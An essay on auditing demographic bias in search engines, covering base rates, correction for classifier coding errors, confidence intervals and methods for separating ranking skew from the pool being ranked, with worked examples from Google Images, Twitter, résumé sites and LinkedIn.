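The results for individual chambers support this less well. Compared with the actual membership, women were significantly under-represented in 20 chambers and significantly over-represented in 21. In the US Senate, for example, they were 5.8 percentage points below their real share. If Google's results matched every parliament apart from noise, 84 tests at the 5% level would produce about four significant differences, not 41. The average was accurate largely because errors in one direction offset errors in the other.

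The correlation between the real share of women and the share in the images was also fairly weak, at 0.38 for lower chambers and 0.57 for upper ones. The researchers repeated the audit in March 2024, using 20 automated browsers in each of 11 places to search for 20 chambers. Each additional percentage point of women in a chamber was associated with only half a point more in Google's images.

Even when the base rate is exact, the pictures may also not show the population it describes. A photograph of a parliamentary chamber may predate an election that brought in more women, or it may show visitors, ministers or a foreign head of state. An auditor could check the faces against the official list of members, which would be slow for 58,343 people but feasible for a few countries.

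### Where there is no good base rate

Gleason and colleagues had no census figure for skin tone, so they compared skin tones with 5.5, the midpoint of the Monk scale. That would be the average if people were spread evenly over the scale's ten steps.

The most common step on both engines was 2. Steps 1 to 3 covered 63 to 69% of the images on Google and 67 to 72% on Bing, compared with the 30% that an even spread would give. Google's average was 0.07 to 0.35 of a step darker than Bing's. Results for the different categories of query overlapped too much for the researchers to tell whether, for example, those for fashion were lighter than those for sports.

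Whether the pictures are lighter than the public depends on the public's average skin tone on the same scale, which nobody has measured. If the 59% of Americans who are white averaged 2.5 and everyone else averaged 5.5, both figures invented for illustration, the population average would be 0.59 × 2.5 + 0.41 × 5.5, or about 3.7. Google's average of 3.19 is 2.3 steps below the scale's midpoint, but it would be only about half a step below this population average. The figure adjusted for the coders' own skin tones, 3.55, would nearly match it. Different guesses about the two averages could make the gap larger again. I wouldn't rely on any claim about its size until someone measures a representative sample of the public.

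The age results have a better base rate, the median US age of 38.9. People aged 40 or younger made up 81 to 87% of the images on both engines, compared with roughly half the population. The most common age band was 20 to 30. In 11 of the 15 query categories, the average age in the images was significantly below the national median. Gleason and colleagues call this a bias against older people.

The national median age is the wrong comparison for some categories. Searches about children should return children, and soldiers and athletes are younger than the general public. It's harder to think of a reason why the people in results for medicine and food should be so young. The median also includes everyone under 18, so for subjects that mainly involve adults, the right comparison would be an older age, and the gap would be wider.

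Migrants are a harder case, because the word has several meanings. In a 2022 audit, Aleksandra Urman and her colleagues queried six search engines about migrants in English and German. According to Gleason and colleagues' summary, the results over-represented non-white people and under-represented women. Governments estimate the share of women among migrants, but the figure depends on whether "migrant" means anyone who has moved abroad or only people seeking asylum. The base rate for race is even less certain, since official statistics usually record a migrant's country of birth or nationality, not race. An auditor would have to guess the racial make-up of each nationality, then decide whether to count the migrants in one country or in the whole world.

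Pictures of artificial intelligence have no real population to be compared with. Makhortykh and colleagues, who audited them in February 2020, say that they had no clear baseline. Following Otterbacher and colleagues, they treated unequal retrievability as the sign of bias, meaning that an engine returns pictures with one characteristic more readily than pictures with another. On most engines, over 90% of the images gave AI some human feature, such as a brain or a humanlike robot. Many were abstract, without any recognisable race. When the researchers could assign a race, it was nearly always white, and they counted robots made of white material as white. The mix of male and female figures was more even.

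Defining bias as unequal retrievability still assumes a base rate. An auditor who calls the results skewed towards white figures must be comparing them with some other mix, and the implied one is an equal split between white and non-white figures. Comparing the engines with each other is safer. Non-white figures appeared only on the non-Western engines, and this difference holds whatever the right proportion is. But it doesn't show which engine is biased, and a handful of images could change it, because there were only 10 to 16 distinct pictures in each set of ten results.

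### What a page does to the people who see it

The argument for equal numbers depends largely on whether search results affect people's beliefs. Several teams have tested whether they do by showing people altered results pages.

Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations, waited two weeks, showed them a page of eight images with an altered gender mix, and asked again. With all percentages written as fractions, the average second answer followed this equation:

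second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × women's share of the images

The often-quoted 7% is the last coefficient, not a seven-point change in estimates. By this equation, replacing a page showing 11% women with one showing 27% would raise the average estimate by 0.07 × 16, or about 1.1 points, and a page with equal numbers of men and women would raise it by 2.7. One viewing therefore changes people's idea of a familiar job only a little. Kay and colleagues suspect that years of viewing do more, but they didn't test this. Gleason and colleagues mention a later replication in which the pictures also affected how interested people were in a job and whether they expected to feel valued in it.

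The effects look larger when people know nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans made-up results pages for four obscure trades, such as peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). At first, participants tended to assume that the workers were men. They named a woman as the more likely worker in 31% of answers after seeing a page with 90% men, and in 58% after a page with equal numbers of men and women. They also chose a woman more often after the balanced page when asked to hire one of two candidates. The choices were hypothetical and came right after the pictures, so the effect on real employers is probably smaller.

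Rohrbach and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 607 people in the United States and Britain, using invented image results for the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. People who saw one woman for every nine men underestimated the real share of women by an average of 10.9 percentage points. Those who saw equal numbers were almost exactly right on average, though their page overstated the share of women. The experiment didn't include a page with the true share, so it doesn't establish whether an accurate page would have led to better estimates than an equal one. The page with 10% women was also far more extreme than the ones the researchers had found on Google, where women averaged close to 30%.

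Guilbeault and colleagues tested how pictures and text affect people's associations between occupations and gender. They recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group looked up 22 occupations on Google and uploaded a picture of each. A second group did the same with written descriptions from Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as guitars. All three groups then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the picture group's associations were 0.06 stronger on average than those of either other group, and reading text made no difference. That average is small, but the difference was large for some occupations. "Model" scored −0.32, moderately female, in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. Three days later, only the picture group still differed from the control group on a test of unconscious associations,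 a kind of test whose reliability psychologists dispute.

Given this evidence, the choice of standard matters most for subjects that users know little about. People have seen many other portrayals of nurses and chief executives, so an inaccurate page about them has less influence. A page about perukers may be all they have to go on. If the trade were 90% male, a gender-balanced page would mislead users about it but also make them more willing to hire a woman. Accuracy and reducing hiring bias conflict in such cases, and no experiment can show which should take priority.

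### Choosing before counting

The consumer agency from the earlier example has three sets of queries, and no single base rate suits them all. For job titles, it uses each country's own labour statistics and also shows an equal split for readers who prefer that comparison. For real searches, it uses the gender and age of the adult population, except in categories such as children and sports, where it compares one engine with another. It reports skin tone as a distribution, without calculating a gap. For character traits, it compares each result with the result for "person".

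The agency writes these choices down before it collects any images. Otherwise, someone who had already seen that women were 11% of the images for "CEO" could choose a base rate of 27% or 4% to get the verdict they wanted.

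## Do job searches exaggerate the gender split of the workforce?

The large audits disagree about whether job searches exaggerate the gender split across many jobs. Kay and colleagues, who searched Google in 2013, concluded that image results slightly exaggerate the gender split of the workforce. Pew Research Center searched Google in 2018 and found the pictures more mixed than the workforce. Both found, on average, fewer women in the pictures than in the workforce. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams labelled and counted people.

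### Two patterns and two formulas

Stereotype exaggeration means that the majority group in an occupation has an even larger share of the search results than of the workforce, so image results show too few women as plumbers and too many as nurses. Systematic under-representation of women means that the results show too few women in both jobs. Both patterns produce too few women in male-dominated jobs, so an auditor needs female-dominated jobs to tell them apart.

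Kay and colleagues fitted two regressions to their 45 occupations. Both use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a share of 50%, −1.1 for 25% and +1.1 for 75%.

Formula A: log-odds of women in the images = a + b × (women's share of the workforce − 0.5)

Formula B: log-odds of women in the images = a + b × (log-odds of women in the workforce)

For a job whose workers are half women, the last term in both formulas is zero, so *a* alone determines what the images show. A negative *a* means that the images under-represent women. Formula A gives an S-shaped curve, and if *b* is large enough, the images for most lopsided jobs are more lopsided than the workforce. Formula B with *b* = 1 multiplies women's odds by the same factor in every job. The table uses Kay and colleagues' estimate of *a*, −0.26, and invented values of *b*.

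| Women in the workforce | Women in images, formula B (b = 1) | Women in images, formula A (b = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 70% | 78% |
| 85% | 81% | 86% |

In the last column, exaggeration and under-representation add up for male-dominated jobs and nearly cancel for female-dominated ones. Kay and colleagues describe this pattern in their results, where male-dominated jobs looked even more male in the pictures and female-dominated jobs looked about right.

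The estimate of *a* was −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.07. This gives an odds ratio of *e*^−0.26, or 0.77. For a job that is half women, the workforce odds are 1, so the odds in the images are 0.77 and women's share of the images is 0.77 ÷ 1.77, or 43.5%. The paper gives this as about 45%. The 95% interval for that share is 38.9% to 48.2%, which excludes 50%, so the evidence that women are under-represented is fairly good.

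The evidence for exaggeration is weaker. Vuong's test, which compares how probable two models make the same data, favoured formula A with z = 1.55 and a one-sided p-value of 0.06. An auditor with no prior reason to expect formula A to fit better would use the two-sided value, 0.12. The comparison is also indirect, because formula B can describe exaggeration too if *b* is greater than 1. A more direct test would estimate *b* in formula B and check whether its confidence interval lies above 1.

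Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared image results for common occupations with the 2020 workforce and found little improvement since Kay and colleagues' searches. Where women were 50% of the workers, they were 42% of the people in the images, which is within the earlier interval. Where people of colour were 22% of the workers, the same as their share of the whole US workforce, they were 16% of the people in the images. This gap is smaller than the gap for women in percentage points (6 against 8) but larger in proportion, because people of colour appeared at 73% of their actual share and women at 84% of theirs.

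### Pew's 105 jobs

Pew Research Center collected over 10,000 images between July and September 2018 and used a program to code the gender of each face. Across the 105 jobs, women averaged 40% of the people in the images and 46% of the workers in 2017. Men were over-represented in 60 jobs (57%) and women in 44, and the results for "pharmacist" matched the workforce exactly. A straight line fitted to Pew's published figures gives 43% women in the images for a job that is half women. The three audits give very similar estimates of women's under-representation.

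Studies disagree about whether image searches exaggerate the gender split in jobs held mostly by one gender. Pew Research Center concluded that image results show more gender diversity than exists. In 38% of the jobs it studied, at least 80% of the workers were of one gender, but only 21% of the searches showed such a majority. Women were 2% of plumbers but 9% of the people in pictures of plumbers. The figures were 5% and 11% for machinists, and 6% and 15% for truck drivers.

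Pew's table contains 21 jobs that are over 80% male and 19 searches whose pictures were over 80% male. It also contains 19 jobs that are at least 80% female, but only three searches ("model", "dietitian" and "receptionist") had pictures that were at least 80% female. All 21 male-dominated jobs had a higher share of women in their pictures than in their workforce, and all 19 female-dominated jobs had a lower share. Search results that understated the gender split would produce this pattern, but so would accurate results if the program that labelled the pictures made occasional mistakes.

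### How coding errors flatten a gap

Suppose a page shows 100 people, 5 women and 95 men, and a program codes 90% of each gender correctly. It recognises 4.5 of the women on average, but it also codes 9.5 of the men as women. The audit reports 14% women, and two thirds of those "women" are men. In general,

observed share = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

where *p* is the true share of women, *s* is the proportion of women coded as women and *c* is the proportion of men coded as men. Rearranging gives the true share:

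p = (observed share + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

For the example, this is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 5%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and use it to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it makes mistakes.

Coding errors pull the measured share of women in every job towards the same value, (1 − c) ÷ (2 − s − c), where s and c are the proportions of women and men that the program classifies correctly. If the program recognises both genders equally well, that value is 50%, so male-dominated jobs seem to have more women than they do and female-dominated jobs fewer. If it recognises men better, the value is lower, and the errors also make women seem under-represented overall.

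Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the correction. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) describes how a model could be right 76% of the time while recognising 93% of men and only 60% of women. On a page with equal numbers of men and women, that model would classify 33.5% of the people as women. Six of the eight kinds of model the researchers tested were better at recognising men.

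### Correcting Pew's figures

Pew's program scored 95% on photographs held back from its training collections. To check it on real search results, the researchers had three online workers label a random sample of 996 faces as male or female. The workers agreed on 924 of them, and on these the program was 88% accurate. It recognised 90% of the men, and 93% of the faces it labelled male were men. These figures suggest that the 924 faces were about 660 men and 264 women, and that the program recognised about 83% of the women.

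If 90% of men (*c* = 0.90) and 83% of women (*s* = 0.83) are labelled correctly, the observed share of women is 0.10 + 0.73 × *p*, where *p* is the true share. A page of only men would be measured as 10% female, and a page of only women as 83%. A page would need to be 96% female to be measured as 80% female, which explains why the audit found so few such searches. The observed share equals the true share only when the true share is 37%.

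Applying the inverse formula to each of Pew's jobs, and averaging within groups, gives these figures.

| Women's share of the workforce | Jobs | Workforce average | Images as coded | Images corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 21 | 10.7% | 20.1% | 13.8% |
| 20% to 80% | 65 | 45.1% | 39.3% | 40.2% |
| 80% or more | 19 | 88.2% | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| All jobs | 105 | 46.0% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

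After the correction, 41 of the 105 searches are at least 80% one gender, compared with 40 of the jobs, so coding errors could account for the entire difference between 21% and 38%.

They don't account for everything in the table. The pictures of female-dominated jobs still underrepresent women by about 11 points. The totals match only because the jobs that are lopsided in the pictures differ from those that are lopsided in the workforce. After correction, 30 searches are at least 80% male and only 11 are at least 80% female. The male group includes "general manager", "butcher" and "film director", whose workforces are more mixed. The overall shortfall of women only falls from 5.6 points to 4.3, because the average share was already close to the fixed point.

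The corrected figures suggest that women are under-represented in search results for most kinds of job. They don't support Kay and colleagues' finding that the results make male-dominated jobs look even more male, since women's average corrected share of the results for those jobs is 3 points above their share of the workforce. That difference is also too small to count as evidence that the results make those jobs look less male.

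### Where the correction fails

The formula sometimes gives impossible answers when applied to single pages. It turns Pew's 9% for "plumber" into −1% and its 87.5% for "model" into 106%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, for medical tests, that the estimate is negative whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate, which here is the 10% of men coded as women. Sampling error can cause this, and so can an error rate that varies from page to page.

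The figure for chief executives suggests that the program's error rate varies between searches. Pew's program found 10% women, and correcting for its average error rate reduces that to 0.3%. Yet human coders had found 11% in Kay and colleagues' images for "CEO" five years earlier. Pew's researchers noticed that many of the misclassified faces were blurred, small or partly hidden. Chief executives mostly appear in clear portraits, so the program probably made far fewer mistakes on them than on mechanics bent over engines. Using the average error rate overcorrects searches with clear faces and undercorrects the others, and the count of 41 lopsided searches depends on this correction.

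The correction is least reliable for low shares. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a program to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that when what is being counted is very rare, uncertainty about the false-positive rate outweighs everything else. The paper applies the correction only to a subset of reports where such mentions are common. An auditor could similarly report the correction for groups of jobs and have people check the labels on the pages for the most lopsided jobs, or on every page, as Ulloa and colleagues did.

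Changing negative estimates to zero biases their average. In simulations that sampled about 10 people from a population of 100, *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) found slightly biased estimates when the true share was 10% and linked the bias to this practice. An auditor who averages over many jobs should keep the −1% estimate for plumbers.

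Comparing two sets of images is safer than comparing images with a labour survey. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that if a classifier makes the same errors in two samples, the constant part of the error cancels and the difference is multiplied by s + c − 1, where s and c are the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Pew's program would measure a true difference of 10 points between two search engines as 7.3 points. The errors don't cancel in a comparison with a labour survey, because the program classifies the pictures but not the workers.

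Coding errors could also affect a smaller audit that seems to contradict Kay and colleagues. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (Singh, Chayko and colleagues, 2019) used Bing to collect pictures of librarians, nurses, computer programmers and civil engineers from four websites. If the pictures exaggerated the gender split of the workforce, women would be over-represented among the nurses and librarians. According to Ulloa and colleagues' summary, women were under-represented in all four jobs on Twitter, Wikipedia and the *New York Times* site. But a program coded the gender of the people pictured, and because most nurses are women, even a fairly accurate program would undercount them. Singh and colleagues estimated the program's errors, as any audit using this method should.

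### Confidence intervals for gaps

In 2015, Duke-Williams hand-counted the men and women on Google's first screen of results for various jobs. For "teacher", 83% were women, compared with 74% of teachers in England. He pointed out that one different image could easily change the result, since each screen showed only 20 to 40 people. With 30 people, the 95% interval around 83% is about 13 points either way, so the 9-point gap is weak evidence that Google exaggerates the gender split.

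The interval for an average over many jobs should come from the variation between jobs. Its margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the jobs' gaps, divided by the square root of the number of jobs. Pew's 105 gaps average −5.6 points with a standard deviation of 14.8, so the margin is 1.96 × 14.8 ÷ √105, or 2.8 points, and the interval runs from about −8.4 to −2.8. Treating 10,000 images as independent would have given a margin of about one point.

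Pew's better-known figure, that men were over-represented in 57% of jobs, is less informative. If each job were equally likely to over-represent men or women, 60 or more of the 104 jobs would lean the same way more than 10% of the time. The count also leaves out the size of each gap, which matters because ten jobs account for over half of the total shortfall. Without those ten, the average gap would be −2.7 points.

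These intervals leave out the sampling error in the base rate, which comes from a labour survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, as *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) notes in a comparison that uses the 2025 figures, and the percentages for larger occupations still have sampling error. The standard error of a gap is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two percentages. Suppose that a page shows 100 people, 55% of them women, and that a survey reached 80 workers in the job (an invented number), 69% of them women. Each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the standard error of the gap is 7.2 points. The gap of −14 points then has an interval from −28 to 0.

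Something similar may have happened with telemarketers. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, Kay and colleagues found that women made up 64% of the images and about half of the workforce. Pew's figures five years later were 55% of the images and 69% of the workforce. Correcting for coding errors raises Pew's 55% to 61%, close to the earlier 64%, so most of the apparent change from too many women in the images to too few comes from the labour statistics. Either the workforce changed or the survey reached different people.

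An auditor who corrects for coding errors has to widen the interval again. Dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 increases the sampling error, by a factor of 1.37 for Pew's program. *s* and *c* are also estimates, which adds further uncertainty. For Pew's male-dominated jobs, the uncertainty in *c* alone makes the corrected 13.8% uncertain by about 2.7 points either way, even though the test sample included 660 men.

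The bootstrap can handle all of this together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, gives a procedure that auditors could use with queries in place of papers. Each time the researchers resampled the papers, they also drew new error rates from the range consistent with their test sample, then applied the correction formula. The method still assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on everything it codes, which the chief executives' page gives reason to doubt.

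### What else could explain the conflict

Google's results seem to have changed little in the five years between the audits, judging by the few jobs that can be compared. Women's share of the pictures of chief executives was almost the same in both years, as was the corrected figure for telemarketers.

The choice of jobs matters more. Pew split the survey's joint categories, which Kay and colleagues had dropped, and gave each part the same base rate. Singers and musicians share a workforce figure of 38% women, but the images showed 62% women for "singer" and 29% for "musician". The singers' result is the largest over-representation of women in Pew's table, and it may only reflect a higher share of women among singers than among instrumentalists. About 30 of the 105 titles share a base rate with a related title. Some titles also cover different jobs in the survey than in image searches. The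 images for "interviewer" fall 35 percentage points short of the workforce share of women, one of the largest shortfalls, but the survey's interviewers are mostly clerical staff who collect information, while the pictures probably include journalists and job interviews. These mismatches add scatter, which tends to make lopsided jobs look less lopsided in the images.

The two teams also counted people differently. Pew kept a job if more than half of its images showed only people doing that job, then counted every face, including any clients or bystanders in the other images. If one face in ten belonged to a bystander and half the bystanders were women, a job with 10.7% women would appear to have 14.6%, even without coding errors. That is enough to explain the small excess of women that remains in the male-dominated jobs after the correction.

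Kay and colleagues' filter could have the opposite effect. They aimed to keep only images in which everyone was the same gender, which favours the majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job is 20% women and that, of 100 pictures of it, 70 show one person and 30 show a randomly chosen pair. About 14 of the single portraits and one of the pairs show only women, while 56 portraits and 19 pairs show only men. The filter removes the other ten pairs, which are mixed. Women then make up 17% of the remaining pictures instead of 20%. In a job that is 80% women, the same filter raises their share to 83%. An accurate search engine would therefore seem to exaggerate stereotypes slightly, as the team reported.

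The largest audit with human coders, by Guilbeault and colleagues, found women under-represented by 3.5 points compared with the workforce. The shortfall grew when the team replaced the coders with a program, as one would expect from a program that recognises men better than women.

No audit has yet shown convincingly that Google's pictures exaggerate or understate the gender split of the workforce. A better test would have people code only the workers in each picture, keep the mixed groups, fit formula B and report *b* with its interval. A *b* above 1 would mean the pictures exaggerate the split, and a *b* below 1 would mean they understate it.

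## How can the ranking be told apart from the material it ranks?

If a gap remains after every check on labels and base rates, the engine may be ranking pictures of women low, or it may have few such pictures to rank. These causes call for different remedies, because a search company controls its ranking but not whom architecture firms photograph.

### Splitting the gap

If an auditor knows a group's share of the pool, meaning all the indexed items that match the query, the gap divides exactly into two parts:

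gap = (pool share − base rate) + (top-k share − pool share)

The second bracket is the ranking skew. In the invented architect example, women were 40% of the population, 30% of the pool and 25% of the top results, so the gap divides into −10 points that arose before the ranking and a ranking skew of −5 points. If the page holds only 20 results, each showing one person, that skew amounts to one picture, because a page that matched the pool would show six women and this one shows five.

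A random draw of 20 pictures from this pool would include five or fewer women about 42% of the time. The women's share in such draws has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20), or 10.2 percentage points, twice the skew. A random draw is a sensible benchmark because it shows what to expect from a ranking that ignores gender and everything correlated with it.

Averaging over many queries reduces the noise. If chance were the only source of variation, an auditor would need about 33 such queries for an 80% probability of detecting an average skew of −5 points at the usual 5% significance level. But the true skew may also vary between queries, since an engine may rank women low for "architect" and high for "designer". Suppose it varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, another invented figure. The combined standard deviation is then √(10.2² + 15²), or 18.2 points, and an auditor should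 plan on (2.8 × 18.2 ÷ 5)², or about 104, queries before attributing a five-point skew to the ranking. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% probability.)

The auditor also has to label the pool, though a random sample is enough. Labelling 200 pictures from each pool adds only 3.2 points of noise per query. Coding errors do less harm here than in a comparison with a labour survey, because the same coders label both the pool and the results.

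### Input, ranking and output bias

For most search engines nobody outside the company can collect the pool, but Twitter's search in 2015 was a partial exception. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, used it to separate the political lean of the tweets that matched a query from the lean that the ranking added. They gave each tweet a score *s* between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic), according to how closely its author's interests resembled those of known Democrats and Republicans. Their measures are:

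input bias = the average score of all the items that match the query

B(i) = the average score of the top i results

output bias = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)) ÷ r, for the top r results

ranking bias = output bias − input bias

The formula gives more weight to results near the top, because the first result counts in every average from B(1) to B(r) and the last counts only in B(r). In a list of 20, the first result carries 18% of the weight, the tenth 3.8% and the twentieth 0.25%.

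An auditor of image search can use the same formulas by scoring each woman 1 and each man 0. Input bias is then women's share of the pool, and output bias is their share of the results page, weighted by position. On the invented architect page, the weighted share is 58% if the five women have the first five places and 4% if they have the last five. The ranking bias is +28 points in the first case and −26 in the second, though the plain ranking skew is −5 in both.

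The weighting has two drawbacks. It makes 20 results only as informative as 11 equally weighted ones, which increases random variation on one page from 10.2 points to 13.8. The weights also come from the formula rather than from measurements of users' attention, unlike the eye-tracking weights that Gleason and colleagues used.

Kulshrestha and colleagues ran 25 queries every ten minutes throughout a week in December 2015 when each party held a presidential debate. They saved the top 20 results each time and collected 8.2 million matching tweets through an interface Twitter provided. The table shows some of the average scores.

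| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Average of 14 Republican candidates | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

An audit of results alone would have found a strong Democratic lean in the search results for Sanders, and most of that lean came from the tweets being ranked. For Bush, people who leaned Democratic wrote slightly more of the tweets, but the ranking put Republicans' tweets on top.

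The researchers then sorted the same tweets only by number of retweets. For Bush, this produced a ranking bias of −0.46, close to the −0.40 of Twitter's own ranking, and the figures were similarly close for most other queries. Most of the bias in Twitter's ranking could therefore have come from users' choices about what to share, without any rule about politics. An image search engine that ranks popular pictures higher could acquire a gender skew in the same way.

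*Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, reports that only 74.8% of the tweets in the search results were also in the stream the researchers had collected, so even this pool was incomplete. If the missing tweets leaned differently from the rest, the measured input bias is wrong, and the ranking bias is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction. The paper also covers Google's text results, but there the researchers measured only output bias because they considered it infeasible to gather every relevant link.

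### Estimating a pool that nobody can see

Auditors of Google Images are in the same position. They can estimate the pool in three ways, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Estimate of the pool | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results far down the list | the long list has the same mix as the pool | the list may share the skew of the top results |
| Results from a rival engine | both engines have similar pools | a difference may come from the index |
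| Results for reworded queries | the rewording does not change the pool's mix | different people use different words |

The simplest way to estimate the pool is to keep scrolling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pool contains thousands of pictures and is 30% women, the top 20 results are 25% women, and the next 180 are 28% women. The top 200 are 27.7% women, so an auditor who used them as the pool would report a ranking skew of −2.7 points instead of −5, because the ranking also shaped the longer list. The error can also go the other way. Far down the results for "architect", an engine may run short of pictures of architects and show their clients or students, who have a different gender mix.

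This method also requires a lot of labeling. To detect a five-point skew with reasonable confidence, the consumer agency from the earlier example would have to label about 20,800 images (104 × 200). That is twice what its budget allows, so it reports its gaps without separating the ranking's contribution from that of the material being ranked.

Comparing rival engines takes less work. Kulshrestha and colleagues suggest running the same queries on Google and Bing, assuming the two rank similar collections. If Bing showed 35% women for "architect" and Google 25%, Google's ranking would be the likely cause. But the engines may have crawled different sites, and the researchers' comparison of Google with Twitter's news search shows how much that can affect results. On average, 24% of Google's results for presidential candidates came from the candidates' own websites and social media profiles,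 compared with 7% on Twitter. Google's results for Republican candidates leaned Republican and Twitter's leaned slightly Democratic, at least partly because the two engines had different material to rank.

Agreement between two search engines doesn't show that either ranks fairly. If both rank results partly by clicks, and users of both tend to click on men, both will have the same skew toward men.

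An auditor could merge the image results for several wordings, such as "architect", "architects" and "architect portrait", and treat the merged set as a sample of the pool. This assumes that the wordings draw on nearly the same pictures. On Twitter, similar wordings had very different pools. The input bias was 0.19 for "#democraticdebate" and 0.56 for "#demdebate", although both refer to the same event, because supporters of different parties prefer different hashtags. The effect of the ranking also differed, moving results for "republican debate" 0.26 towards the Democrats and results for "rep debate" 0.09 towards the Republicans. Captions could cause similar trouble in image search if, for example, studio portraits on company websites use "architect" and news photographs use "designer".

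I would treat an estimate as reasonable evidence of ranking skew only if all three methods showed skew in the same direction, and even then I wouldn't trust the estimate's size.

### Regression on résumé sites

Unlike image search, candidate search on job sites gives auditors profiles that list many of the things on which the site might reasonably rank people, such as job title, skills and experience. An auditor can therefore check whether men and women with similar profiles rank similarly.

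*Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2018) examines how Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder rank candidates. The researchers searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. Their regression predicts the base-2 logarithm of a candidate's rank from visible features, including how well the job title matches the query, years of experience, education and how recently the candidate updated the résumé, and from the estimated probability that the candidate is a man. A negative coefficient means that the feature is associated with a position nearer the top of the results.

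Because the model uses the logarithm of rank, the effect is proportional. A coefficient of −0.042 multiplies the rank by 2^−0.042, or 0.971, so if a woman is ranked 50th, the predicted rank for a man with the same visible features is 48.6. The table gives the results for the top 100 candidates.

| Site | Gender coefficient | Predicted place of a man whose female equivalent is 50th |
|---|---|---|
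| Indeed | −0.042 | 48.6 |
| Monster | −0.028 | 49.0 |
| CareerBuilder | −0.071 | 47.6 |

Each difference is statistically significant but amounts to only 1 to 2.5 places. For comparison, the difference between the least and the most recently updated résumé on Indeed corresponds to a move from 50th place to about 12th.

The researchers checked these results on matched samples, which compared each man with women who had the same job title, city and education and similar experience. They also repeated the analysis on the top 1,000 candidates. The gender coefficient was negative in all 12 models and significant in 11. Raw averages are a poor guide. Among CareerBuilder's top 1,000, women ranked 38 places below men on average, but the difference was less than one place in the matched sample, so most of the raw difference came from the jobs, cities and profiles of the people being compared.

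The main objection to such a regression is that it can include only the features that the researchers could see. Suppose a site also ranks candidates by how often recruiters have clicked on them. If that number is higher for men than for women with the same visible features, the regression attributes the effect of clicks to gender. In general,

estimated gender effect = true gender effect + (effect of the hidden feature × the difference in that feature between men and women with the same profile)

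In an invented example, a hidden feature runs from 0 to 1 and has a coefficient of −0.5, and men average 0.08 more than comparable women. Multiplying that difference by the coefficient gives −0.04, which would explain almost all of Indeed's coefficient without any direct effect of gender. Matching candidates doesn't solve this, because it uses the same visible features. The model's close fit to most of the sites' rankings doesn't rule out such a feature either, because an effect of two places in 50 is small enough to fit in the remaining error.

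The team also ran controlled experiments, which showed that the sites did not use candidates' inferred gender as an explicit ranking feature, according to the abstract reprinted on the research site beSpacific. A hidden feature is therefore the more likely explanation. The skew is still harmful, because a woman loses the same two places whether the site uses her gender or something linked with it.

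### Narrow queries on LinkedIn

LinkedIn's Talent Search, another tool for recruiters, first retrieves the candidates who match a query, then ranks them by a score that combines how qualified they seem with how likely they are to reply to the recruiter. To see every candidate retrieved, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, wrote queries that matched fewer than 1,000 candidates, the most their subscription showed per query. They took real job advertisements, had an AI model turn each one into four or five combined requirements, and tightened the wording by hand until the list was short enough to read to the end.

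They inferred gender from first names, and the results matched their own labels for 95% of a sample of 5,700 profiles. In nearly every query, women made up a smaller share of the top 25 candidates than of the pool. The difference had almost disappeared by about rank 75.

Women's shortfall near the top of the rankings is more informative than its disappearance further down, because their cumulative share of a complete list must equal their share of the pool by the last candidate. Six of the eight queries with the most complete data had fewer than 200 candidates, and by rank 75 a reader had seen about half of some of these pools. Shares near the top of any list also vary by chance, but chance should put women above their pool share about as often as below it, and here they were nearly always below.

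The study also tested a promise. In 2019 LinkedIn published a method for reordering candidates so that, at every depth *k*, each gender's count equals its share of the pool times *k*, rounded up or down. For a pool with 30% women, the top 20 would always contain exactly six women and the top 25 either seven or eight. LinkedIn measured success with a statistic called skew:

skew of a group = ln(its share of the top k ÷ its share of the pool)

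On the invented architect page, women's skew is ln(25 ÷ 30), or −0.18, and men's is ln(75 ÷ 70), or +0.07. MinSkew is the lower of the two, −0.18. LinkedIn reported that its method had raised the average MinSkew for the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, or from 77% to 99% of the expected share. Behzad and colleagues found values significantly below −0.011 for the top 25, 50, 75 and 100.

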